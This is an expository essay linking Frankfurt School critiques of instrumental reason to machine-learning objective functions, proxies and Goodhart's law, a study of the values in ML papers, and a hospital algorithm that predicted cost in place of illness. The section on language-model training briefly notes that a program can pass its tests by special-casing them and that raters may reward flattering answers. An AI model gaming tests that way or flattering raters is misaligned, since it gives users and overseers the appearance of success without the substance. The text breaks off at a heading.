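# Instrumental rationality and efficiency in machine learning, and whether they can be redirected toward human needs

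## Means, ends and objective functions

In machine learning, engineers choose a quantity that a computer can measure and have the computer adjust a program to make that quantity as small or as large as they can, instead of writing the program's rules by hand. The quantity might be the share of wrong answers or the minutes people spend on a website. This resembles what philosophers call instrumental rationality, which is choosing efficient means to an end without asking whether the end is worth having.

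Critical theorists, working in the tradition that the Frankfurt School began in the 1920s, study how forms of reason, technology and culture sustain domination. Many of them argue that designing machines in this way favours people who already have money and power, because those people choose what to measure and can pay for it. Some economists agree on other grounds. Maximilian Kasy, who defines AI as the maximisation of a measurable reward, thinks the problem lies in who picks the reward, while the writer Evgeny Morozov argues for computing without fixed goals. They disagree about whether it is enough to keep the method of optimisation and change what people optimise, or who decides it. Philosophers had much the same argument about technology in general in the 1960s.

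### Reason as a tool

The distinction behind the argument comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who sorted social action into four types: habitual, emotional, instrumentally rational and value-rational. A person acting in the instrumentally rational way forms expectations about how things and other people will behave, and uses them as means to calculated ends. A manufacturer who moves a factory to a town with lower wages is acting this way. Value-rational action comes from belief in the worth of the act itself, whatever its results. An example is a pacifist who refuses to fight, knowing that the refusal will save nobody. The refusal looks irrational to the manufacturer, and Weber thought such acts must look more irrational the more absolute the value behind them. He meant the types as extremes, and real conduct nearly always mixes them, as Weintraub stresses in *Weber on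 social action, rationality, & political ethics* (2005).

The economist Amartya Sen gives an example of instrumental rationality on its own. An "instrumental rationalist" sees a man cutting off his toes with a blunt knife and advises him to use a sharper one.

Weber thought that calculation of this sort was taking over the modern West. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) lists double-entry bookkeeping, factory discipline, formal law and professional bureaucracy as places where he saw it. He thought predictable institutions help people plan their lives and pursue their own ends, but also turn them into cogs and confine them in what his translators called an "iron cage". Weber also held that scholarship can judge means objectively but not ends, which remain a matter of commitment. If he was right, somebody has to choose the goal of a calculating system, because nobody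 can calculate which goal is correct.

Max Horkheimer, the director of the Frankfurt School's institute, turned Weber's worry into an accusation. In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947) he contrasted "objective" reason, which was supposed to show people which ends were right, with "subjective" reason, which concerns only whether a means suits a purpose, usually staying alive or getting ahead. Horkheimer argued that modern thought had kept only the subjective kind, so that calling something reasonable now meant that it was good for something else. Arguments for freedom or justice then begin to sound like statements of taste, such as preferring red to blue, and democratic ideals come to rest on whatever interests people happen to have. He blamed this narrowing of reason for the rise of authoritarian rule and for an entertainment industry that manages its audiences. He offered less of a remedy, since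 he did not believe that anyone could simply bring back the old metaphysics.

His colleague Herbert Marcuse extended the charge from ways of thinking to science and machinery. In *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) argues that modern physics separates the true from the good by describing nature only in terms of what physicists can quantify. He grants that technology is neutral in the ordinary sense: a computer, he writes, can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well. But he objects that this neutrality suits domination. A method that strips things of any purpose of their own makes them material for anyone's purpose, and employers did the same to people when they began to count workers as interchangeable units of labour time. Marcuse calls this the "technological a priori", meaning that people who approach the world technically see it as stuff to control before they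 have built any particular machine. Rising living standards then make the arrangement hard to oppose. Marcuse opens the book by calling the outcome a comfortable and "democratic unfreedom".

The link between physics and wage labour is the weak point in this argument. Marcuse himself asks whether the parallel is only sociological hindsight, but he answers by analysing the concept of science, whereas a sceptic would want the history of an instrument or factory. *Marcuse or Habermas* (Feenberg, 1996) reconstructs a smaller argument, which is easier to test, from an essay Marcuse wrote on Weber. Efficiency is the ratio of output to input in any society, but to use it, somebody must decide what counts as an input, an output, waste or a hazard. A change on the assembly line that raises the return on capital and makes the job more painful is efficient if the accounts leave out pain. In machine-learning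 papers, efficiency usually means using less data, time, memory or money to reach the same score, and somebody must likewise decide what the score counts.

### Three answers about redirection

If domination is part of the design, a better design is conceivable, and Marcuse hoped for an entirely different science and technology. He thought that once class society had ended, people would treat nature as having potentialities of its own, which human work could develop instead of destroying. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who took his doctorate under Marcuse, illustrates the idea by contrasting the architect Ludwig Mies van der Rohe, whose buildings display power, with Frank Lloyd Wright, whose buildings fit in with the land around them. The example helps, but it doesn't show what a different science would be, because both men's buildings stand up by the same physics. Marcuse rejected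 any return to the pre-modern study of nature, and Feenberg admits in *Mediation is Message* that what the new science was to involve "remains obscure".

Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's next generation, thought the hope a romantic myth. In a 1968 essay he separated work, which aims at successful control of the world, from interaction, in which people talk in order to reach an understanding. Technology belongs to work. It replaces one human limb or faculty after another with devices, so Habermas called it a project "of the human species as a whole" rather than of any one class or period. On this view technical control is harmless within the sphere of work but does harm when it spreads beyond it. Habermas later called this spread a colonisation of the "lifeworld", his word for the sphere of everyday talk. Markets and bureaucracies, which coordinate people through money and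 power with little need for agreement, expand into matters that people ought to settle by discussion. Feenberg gives the example of infant feeding in the 1930s and 1940s, when doctors promoted formula in the mistaken belief that it was healthier than breast milk. This opened a large market for formula, which spread diarrhoea in countries without clean water.

Habermas wants public discussion to keep technical control within a boundary, and he doesn't call for a new physics. Agger, in *Marcuse & Habermas on New Science*, objects from a Marxist position that this is mere reformism. Feenberg's more damaging objection, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, is that Habermas tinkers with the edges of the system and plays down the values at work inside it. Someone who followed Habermas could protest when a school lets a scoring system decide what children should learn, but would have little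 to say about how a warehouse's scheduling software weighs a worker's rest against a late parcel, because calculation supposedly belongs there.

Feenberg keeps Habermas's boundary but also criticizes how technology is designed inside it, an argument first published as *Subversive Rationalization* (Feenberg, 1992). He argues that technical criteria rarely settle a design, because several solutions usually work and people with interests choose among them. The bicycle is the textbook case. High-wheeled racing machines and low "safety" bicycles were both in use for years, the first for sportsmen who wanted speed and the second for everybody else, who wanted transport. The high wheel looks like a clumsy stage on the way to the modern bicycle only in retrospect.

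Feenberg's best example is the steamboat boiler. American steamboats often blew up in the early nineteenth century. Philadelphia consulted experts on safer boilers in 1816, and the Franklin Institute sent Congress detailed recommendations in 1837, but owners and boilermakers resisted because of the cost, and Congress passed no effective law until 1852. About 5,000 people died in the meantime. In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg reports that accidents fell dramatically once the law required thicker walls and safety valves. The new standard became part of what he calls the technical code, the social decisions that engineers build into an object and then forget. Thick walls are now part of what people mean by a proper boiler, so nobody treats them as an optional expense. Feenberg describes child labour in the same way. In 1844, British factory owners called it inefficient to employ adults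 for work that children did as well or better, and warned that a shorter day would be fatal to trade. After regulation, children became pupils and machinery designers came to assume a more skilled workforce.

Both stories show that a technology can accommodate a demand its owners had called impossible. They are weaker evidence for Feenberg's further claim that better designs can usually be found that remove apparent trade-offs, because he has picked two reforms that worked, one of them after 36 years. Congress also left shipowners free to minimise cost, and they went on doing so after 1852, but they had to meet a minimum standard that voters had imposed. Sympathetic readers have also questioned whether procedure is enough. Kirkpatrick (2017), in *Transforming dystopia with democracy*, argues that democratisation alone is no longer the best answer to the dominant way of designing things, and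 that critics must also appeal to other values.

### What an objective function is

The mathematics that these philosophers left aside dates mostly from the 1940s. Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has written its history in *The Irrational Decision* (2026). According to the announcement of his NYU talk of the same name (2026), mathematicians and engineers developed information theory, linear programming, game theory and neural networks in less than a decade, and these tools became the basis of a new definition of rationality, which Recht calls mathematical rationality. Being rational in this sense means writing a decision down as an optimisation problem and solving it.

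One of the first such problems was to find the cheapest adequate diet. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the amounts of each food, and c₁, c₂ and so on their prices. The task is to minimize the total cost c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … while making sure that the foods together supply enough of every nutrient. The total cost is the objective function, the formula whose value the solver minimizes or maximizes. The nutrient requirements are constraints. Solving such problems was laborious before there were computers. Kun (2026), a programmer who reviewed Recht's book, retells how a team of human calculators spent 120 person-days on one. Reboot's *How We Became (Ir)rational* records that the resulting diet cost less than $40 a year per person in the US at Depression prices, and consisted of flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and navy beans. The solution is correct, but none of the constraints reflected that people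 care how their food tastes. In BCG Henderson Institute's *The Irrational Decision with Ben Recht*, Recht remarks that it is hard to write down every rule and nuance that one wants to capture.

Machine learning applies the same idea to prediction. Recht's picture of it, which the political scientist Henry Farrell quotes at length in Programmable Mutter's *AI has limits, even if many AI people can't see them*, is a spreadsheet with one special column. In the old rows somebody has filled that column in. New rows will arrive with it blank, and the job is to find a formula that fills the blanks well, judging by how it does on the rows where the answer is known. In symbols, the engineer looks for the g that makes this quantity smallest:

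E[l(g(X), Y)]

X is everything the system receives about a case, the ordinary columns. Y is the right answer, the special column, and its entry for a single case is the label. The predictor g turns X into a guess. The loss l measures how bad it is to guess g(X) when the truth is Y. It might be the squared difference, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E is the expectation, the average over all the cases the system will be used on. Engineers don't have all those cases yet, so they minimise the average loss over the rows they do have and test the result on rows they held back.

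Every symbol in an objective function involves human choices, most plainly the loss. Suppose a system raises an alarm when it suspects a disease that has probability p. If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed case, raising the alarm has an expected penalty of 1 − p and staying quiet has an expected penalty of 10p, so the alarm should sound whenever p is above 1/11. If the two penalties are equal, the threshold rises to 1/2. No amount of data can determine whether a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Averaging over all cases also involves a judgement. A system that errs on 2 percent of cases in a group making up 95 percent of the population, and on 40 percent of cases in the remaining 5 percent, has an overall error rate of 3.9 percent, which may look excellent.

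### Labels, proxies and Goodhart's law

Labels come from records that an institution kept for other reasons, from sensors, or from workers who look at pictures and type in what they see. Often these sources do not record what people care about, so engineers use a proxy, a quantity they can measure, in its place. For example, police forces have data on arrests but none on crimes that went unnoticed, and schools have test scores, which are not the same as understanding.

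More data does not correct a bad proxy. Let Y* be what people care about and Y the proxy. With squared loss, the best possible predictor is the average of Y among cases with the same features X. That average equals the average of Y* among those cases plus the average of Y − Y*. More data and faster computers bring the predictor g closer to this sum, which includes the proxy's error. If police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, even a perfect predictor of arrests will include the effect of the extra patrols.

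Using the proxy to make decisions makes the problem worse. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to say that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Part of the reason is that people adapt to the measure, as teachers do when they drill pupils for a test. Another part is selection, which has this effect even when no one cheats. Suppose each candidate's score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. Candidates who score ten points above average are then, on average, only five points above average in true quality, and the other five points are luck. The higher the score required for selection, the more points luck contributes on average.

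### How engineers train a language model

A chatbot is trained on several objectives in turn. In the first stage, X is a stretch of text and Y is the next word or piece of a word. Labelling takes almost no work, because the text already contains Y. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The approach goes back to Claude Shannon's statistical models of English in the 1940s. It produces a system that continues text plausibly, so the system may follow a foolish question with a foolish answer.

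Engineers next ask people to compare pairs of answers, and fit a second model, the reward model, that gives each answer a score r. They fit it so that 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) matches how often raters prefer answer A to answer B. Then they adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the previous stage's model. Another kind of training has become central for reasoning and programming. It replaces the raters with problems that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The reward may be as simple as 1 for success and 0 for failure.

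Each of these quantities is a proxy that can diverge from the aim in its own way. Text on the internet contains common errors as well as truths. Raters may like an answer that flatters them. A program can pass its tests by treating them as special cases while failing on all other inputs.

In passages that Farrell quotes, Recht argues that tasks with clear outcomes and metrics are exactly the ones on which engineers can build machines that outperform people, so a contest scored by such metrics favours the machine from the start. He also argues that nobody can mechanise a task without a clean set of actions, outcomes and measurements. Language models cast some doubt on this second claim. There is no clean metric for a good letter of condolence, yet chatbots write passable ones, because predicted words and raters' preferences turned out to be good enough proxies. Recht's limit therefore falls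 where nobody has found such a proxy, and it moves as people find new ones. On Farrell's reading, Recht concedes something close to this when he says that the only sure way to learn whether machine learning suits a problem is to build a solution that works.

Kun also objects that computing plays only a minor part in the book. Most of the failures Recht describes are policy failures, in medical screening or school closures, that officials could have committed with pencil and paper. The criticism is fair, since the book's subtitle mentions computers. But Weber found the same habit of reasoning in account books, so Kun's point almost confirms the older argument about technical reason.

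### Need, preference and demand

Behind the proxies stands a question about what a system ought to serve. A need is something whose lack does a person serious harm, whether or not the person asks for it. A preference is what a person would choose. The two often part company: a diabetic may prefer cake, and people who have been poor for a long time may stop wanting what they have no prospect of getting. Effective demand is narrower than either. It covers wants backed by the money to pay for them. Adam Smith made the point in 1776 with a very poor man who might like a coach and six horses, but whose wish will never bring one to market. (Economists after Keynes also use the phrase for total spending in an economy, which is a different matter.)

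Two patients could benefit from a treatment, but there is only one course of it. It would save the first from blindness, and she can pay $50, while it would spare the second a week of discomfort, and he can pay $500. A seller who maximises revenue treats the second patient, and so does a planner who adds up willingness to pay. An economist may answer that he gains enough to compensate her and leave both better off, for example with $400, but unless he actually pays her, she goes blind and gets nothing. Clicks and ratings are evidence of preference, and sales are evidence of effective demand. Need is not recorded so conveniently, and somebody has to judge it. A firm that trains a system on the data it already holds will therefore tend to optimise for preference or effective demand, even if nobody there decided against need.

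### How far the comparison holds

The formula E[l(g(X), Y)] takes its end as given. Once someone has chosen the target Y and the loss function l, the procedure that searches for g has no step for checking whether Y is worth predicting. It works equally well for predicting tumours and gambling habits. Habermas could take this neutrality as a sign that the method is harmless within limits. For Marcuse, a method that can serve any end is a cause for worry. Feenberg would see the choice of Y and l as a technical code that the public might help to write.

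Recht comes closest to Habermas in his conditions for using the method at all. As Kun summarises them, success must be unambiguous, measurable and stable over time, the problem must take the form of an optimisation, and the people concerned must agree that such a solution is good enough. Political problems often fail to meet the last condition. Farrell gives the example of a town that can afford a playground or a fire station, and Recht says of such cases that we cannot optimise a trade-off. Strictly speaking, a computer can list the options where doing better on one goal would mean doing worse on the other. It can also pick one of them once somebody has decided how much a fire station is worth relative to a playground, but that relative value is what people disagreed about in the first place.

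The comparison is also loose in ways that affect the argument. A loss function is a mathematical expression, while instrumental rationality is a way of acting, and only people act in Weber's sense. Minimising a loss need not involve domination. Adrien-Marie Legendre, for example, published the method of least squares in 1805 to fit the orbits of comets. Someone may also minimise a loss out of devotion to truth, which is value-rational conduct in Weber's terms. A trained model does not necessarily act to minimise the loss it was trained on, just as people, though shaped by natural selection, do not necessarily try to maximise their number of descendants. A critic who wants to show that a system serves the powerful therefore has to point to the choice of X, Y and l, or to who paid for the search, because minimising a loss is not itself evidence of this.

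The mathematics does limit how certain values can be represented. An engineer can add almost any value, including fairness, to an objective as a weighted term, but a large enough gain in other terms will then outweigh it. The pacifist's refusal can't be traded off in this way. Its nearest mathematical equivalent is a constraint, a condition that every acceptable solution must meet no matter how much it worsens the objective, like the thickness required of a boiler wall after 1852.

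## The values stated in machine-learning papers

To publish a new learning method at a major conference, researchers have to convince reviewers that it is worth having. The reasons they give show what they expect other researchers to value. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) collected such reasons from 100 influential papers and concluded that the values the field favours most, including efficiency, help to concentrate power among people who already have it. The newest of the papers date from 2019, before ChatGPT and before conferences began asking researchers about the social consequences of their work, so the results describe an earlier period in the field.

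### Reading 3,500 sentences

The team took the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose these over a random sample because other researchers look to them as models. Six annotators read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, worked through ten papers together, and added each new value they found to the list. By the end they were checking each sentence for 75 values, some of which they later merged.

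Pairs of annotators read 40 percent of the papers twice and agreed 87 percent of the time about which values were present. That sounds better than it is. Most values are absent from most sentences, and two people who tick very few boxes will agree on nearly all of them. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the values in each paper, the team used a variant of kappa for items that can carry several labels and got 0.45, which researchers usually call moderate. In the simple formula, 87 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.45 would imply a chance agreement rate of about 76 percent.

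The annotators agreed more closely on two questions with fixed answers, whether a paper cited a social need as justification (0.60) and whether it discussed possible harm (0.79). They also ranked the values by frequency in a similar order. The overall ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the labels on any single paper.

### What the writers praised

Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 percent of the papers. The next most common were generalisation, which means working well on new data or tasks (89 percent), building on past work (88 percent), quantitative evidence (85 percent), efficiency (84 percent) and novelty (77 percent). None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

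Of the 100 papers, 68 named no social need. Another 17 named one without explaining how the work would serve it, 11 gave some explanation, and 4 gave a rigorous one, so 15 percent justified the link. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that researchers should spell out and defend such social claims. Only two papers mentioned that the work might do harm, and only one of those discussed it. The 98 that did not mention harm included papers on identifying people in images, swapping faces and synthesising video.

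These papers rarely mention social needs partly because they are technical. One sentence in the sample announces efficient algorithms for projecting a vector onto a certain geometric shape, and it is hard to think of a social need it should have mentioned. The team also had no comparison group, so their count can't show whether chemists or mathematicians mention social needs more often. They acknowledge that many academic fields value novelty.

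Their observations about performance are harder to explain away. The papers consistently measured it as average correctness over all cases, counting each equally, and none discussed an alternative. Such an average can look excellent while the system fails a small group badly, as the earlier example of a 3.9 percent error rate showed. The papers also used "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for higher accuracy. Horkheimer would have recognised this habit of treating higher accuracy as good without asking what purpose it serves.

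It is less certain whether the famous papers resemble the rest. Birhane and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their own annotations and ran them over every NeurIPS and ICML paper from 2008 to 2020. The values ranked in broadly similar order, but most of the classifiers were so inaccurate that the team warned readers not to rely on them. Jiang, August and colleagues had more success in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), where they applied word lists for ten broad values to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Computer-vision researchers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, much as in the hand count. Efficiency was more typical of work on computer architecture and operating systems, so it is hardly unique to machine learning. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade,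 which Jiang and colleagues interpret as AI researchers learning to advertise the merits of their work more explicitly.

### Company ties

Birhane and colleagues also recorded who employed the writers and who paid for the work. They classified 15 firms as big tech, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber.

| Share of the highly cited papers | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| With an author employed by any company | 24% | 55% |
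| With an author employed by big tech | 13% | 47% |
| With any company tie, by employment or funding | 45% | 79% |
| With a big-tech tie, by employment or funding | 21% | 66% |

By 2018/19 company ties were almost as common as university ties, which stood at 81 percent. Company ties have grown, but the most cited papers overstate how common they are in the field overall. Birhane and colleagues cite a count by Ahmed and Wahed in which company employees co-wrote 30 percent of all ICML papers and 35 percent of all NeurIPS papers in 2019, compared with 55 percent of the most cited ones.

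Counting only acknowledged company funding gives much lower figures. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and counted those whose acknowledgements named a company as a funder. Their share rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. These figures are lower bounds, since a company's own researchers seldom acknowledge their employer as a funder. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 percent of the industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of those with none. Company funding may help papers get noticed, or companies may fund researchers who are already successful.

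Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022 to industry, but only six of those of 2024. The six must exclude papers that company staff wrote jointly with others, because Google alone contributed to seven on the 2024 list. Industry still produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, while academia on its own produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the code used to train them. Published papers therefore reveal less about what companies value than they did in 2019.

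### Whether efficiency favours the powerful

Birhane and colleagues counted mentions of efficiency and also examined why the writers wanted it. The aim was usually to scale up, for instance by running a much larger model on the same machines. No writer offered evidence that an efficient method would help poorly funded groups or reduce the demand for hardware, data or energy. The team compare this to the Jevons paradox, named after the Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. In their view, cheaper computation encourages the richest firms to build ever larger models, which nobody else can afford to match.

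One number the study offers in support is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 15 percent of the papers that valued efficiency also valued "requiring few resources". But the study classed low cost, memory efficiency and data efficiency as forms of efficiency, so a paper that praised a method for its low cost could count as valuing efficiency without counting as valuing few resources. The study's own examples are mixed. One praises a system that scales to thousands of machines, as the study's reading would predict. Another describes an image classifier that beats the best existing one while using 8.4 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and running 6.1 times faster. Those savings would be at least as useful to a clinic with one old computer as to Google.

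Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on training and a university group $1,000, and someone finds a method that is ten times cheaper. Both can now train ten times as much, but the firm can still train a thousand times as much as the group, so the group gains nothing if only the best model counts. The group does gain if a fixed standard is good enough. A model that used to cost $5,000, perhaps to sort X-rays in one hospital, now costs $500, which the group can afford. The Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use, would apply to hardware and energy only if people responded to the tenfold saving by training more than ten times as much.

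Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, gets comparable results on several benchmarks because its training data was carefully selected and cleaned. Meanwhile, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The cost of training the largest models is important to Kasy's argument about who chooses objectives. The NeurIPS guidelines, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, list "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML" among the ways to mitigate harm. "Efficiency" covers too many things to be called helpful or harmful in general, so it is more useful to ask who can now afford a particular method but could not before.

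Stated motives are a poor guide to effects. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), by Kalluri and Agnew, two members of the original team, with Birhane and others, traces what became of computer-vision research through more than 40,000 documents, including both papers and the patents that drew on them. The number of papers with later surveillance patents grew more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the version published in *Nature*, adds that in a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents involved extracting data about people, whom the researchers sometimes described as "objects". This is better evidence about power than a count of adjectives, but it is incomplete, since a patent is not a working product and computer vision as a whole grew enormously over the same decades.

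### Whether an algorithm can be neutral

Birhane and colleagues present their results as evidence that machine learning is not value-neutral. They examined how people choose and justify projects, and few philosophers would deny that values enter there. Gabbrielle Johnson makes the bolder claim that even an idealised learning algorithm could not be free of values. Sterkenburg sets out Johnson's argument and disputes part of it in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft of December 2025.

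The argument starts from the fact that data alone never determine how to generalise from them. The line y = x passes through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and so does the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). At x = 4 the line predicts 4 and the curve predicts 10. The data fit both equally well, so a learning algorithm needs a further rule to choose between them, such as a preference for simpler formulas. Defenders of neutrality reply that these rules serve only the search for truth. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn's list of them includes accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

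Johnson answers that nobody can cleanly separate these virtues from social values. The testers of a sleeping drug, for example, kept things simple by ignoring differences between male and female metabolism, and women ended up taking too much of it. Johnson also argues that how many errors are acceptable is an ethical question. An image-recognition program that looks for people can be allowed more errors if it switches on an office light than if it keeps a car from hitting pedestrians. Setting the penalty for a missed disease, in the earlier example, poses the same problem.

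Sterkenburg thinks the first of these arguments is too quick. Data do leave a gap, but machine-learning textbooks give reasons for how to fill it that concern getting the answer right. Somebody's values led to every research project, so the claim that an algorithm involves values is interesting only if those values are among the engineer's reasons for a design choice, either as the real motive or as a justification. Sterkenburg does not defend neutrality, however, and accepts that turning the theory into a working program always involves judgements that are not about truth.

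The sleeping drug example tends to support Sterkenburg. Ignoring women's metabolism was inaccurate as well as unjust, so a researcher who cared only about truth had reason to object. Johnson's point about errors seems sound, and Sterkenburg mostly doesn't address it. But neither argument shows that learning algorithms serve the powerful in particular. If engineers must bring in some values to make an algorithm work, they could bring in different ones, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to redirect the method toward human needs.

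### Asking researchers about harm

NeurIPS began requiring a statement of broader impact in 2020. *AI Ethics Statements* records that the conference replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), NeurIPS also introduced ethics reviews that could lead to rejection.

The current checklist asks whether a paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and researchers may answer no. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical tests, answers no and explains that it mentions one benefit, a defence against researchers who fish for significant results, but does not address any harms. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that the checklist is long and tedious, never reaches readers, and leads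 researchers to think of ethics as bureaucracy.

ICML requires a broader impact statement, but its 2026 call for papers provides a two-sentence version that authors with little to add can copy. This version says that the work aims to advance machine learning and has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers add that authors should consider whether there is more to say. *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024) quotes almost the same wording from two years earlier.

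Nobody seems to have repeated Birhane and colleagues' hand count on papers written under these rules, and a new figure would be hard to compare with their 2 percent. Now that writers have to mention consequences, a mention is weaker evidence that the writer thought about them, because it may be a copied sentence, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

A better test is whether researchers change their work. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ICLR, a third large conference, where reviewers can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. Flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. The team compared versions of 446 flagged papers that did not appear at the conference but later appeared elsewhere. In 217 cases, the researchers had made no visible change to address the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. In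 the other 76, or 17 percent, they had changed their methods or procedures, for instance by removing identifying details or obtaining consent.

These figures may understate the effect of flags, because the team could not count projects that researchers abandoned after receiving one. Some flags were presumably mistaken, and researchers were right to leave their work unchanged in those cases. But a close reading of 25 review histories showed researchers making concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropping them after the paper was rejected. One of the three researchers who agreed to an interview described the revisions to a paper as "mostly metric based". Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences review the ethics of a project much earlier, because by the time reviewers see a paper, its authors have usually chosen the problem, collected the data and run most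 of the experiments.

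## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. Enrolled patients get a team of dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary-care doctor. Places are expensive and scarce, so hospitals and insurers buy software that scores patients and picks out those at highest risk. The industry estimates that tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

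In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these tools and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The software's makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, and it did that well.

### How the software chose patients

The software used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. The claims listed the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The software did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, their doctor received some background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

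Ideally the hospital would enrol the patients who would benefit most from extra care, but to identify them it would have to know how each patient would fare with and without it. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and the software's makers used spending as a proxy for need. The study tested the proxy but not the assumption about benefit.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white, over about 100,000 patient-years between 2013 and 2015. Of these patients, 71 percent had commercial insurance and 29 percent had Medicare, the federal scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The researchers had the software's scores, the data behind them and its training objective, along with the hospital's records of diagnoses and laboratory tests. Outsiders rarely get all of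 this, because companies treat such software as proprietary.

Their test compares patients who have the same score. If R is the score and H is how ill a patient turns out to be, the score treats the two groups alike when, at every value of R,

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, white]

This means Black and white patients with the same score are, on average, equally ill. The main measure of H was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure.

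### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3 percent. Laboratory results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood pressure implied a 7.6 percent difference in death rates, and that the difference in blood sugar implied a 30 percent difference.

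Comparing average scores would have missed the problem. Black patients scored slightly higher on average than white patients, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, because they were sicker overall and cost more ($8,442 a year against $7,540). The equation above also nearly holds if H stands for cost instead of illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Anyone who judged the software by how well it predicted cost would have passed it, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of whether cost was a valid measure would have passed it too.

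Obermeyer and colleagues then estimated who would qualify if the gap were closed. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Among patients who qualified automatically, the Black share rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This increase shows how large the gap was, but no software could have achieved it, because the swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year the score was meant to predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness in advance, Black patients made up 26.7 percent of the highest-risk group.

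### Why an accurate prediction understated illness

Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had higher costs from emergency visits and dialysis.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of care a year for people who can easily see a doctor, and $2,400 for people who can't. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, patients who can easily see a doctor qualify with four conditions, but those who can't need five. Better data would not remove this difference, because the cost predictions are already exactly right.

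Leaving race out of the data did not prevent bias, because the previous year's bills and procedures already reflected how much care each person had received. As long as equally sick people receive unequal care, Obermeyer and colleagues write, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". Patients who had received more care were therefore more likely to get the extra nurses and appointments. Enrolment could also raise a patient's later scores, since these programmes tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home, but the researchers did not measure whether it did.

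Medical spending is close to effective demand, since it records only care that somebody paid for. The case seems to fit the critical theorists' claim that measured objectives favour people with money. But the study compared patients by race, not wealth, and everyone in it had insurance, so it can't show whether poor white patients also received misleadingly low scores, though they may well have. Poverty is one explanation the researchers suggest, because people without a car, child care or time off work miss appointments. They also suggest discrimination and mistrust of doctors, and cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, in which patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

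### Replacing the label

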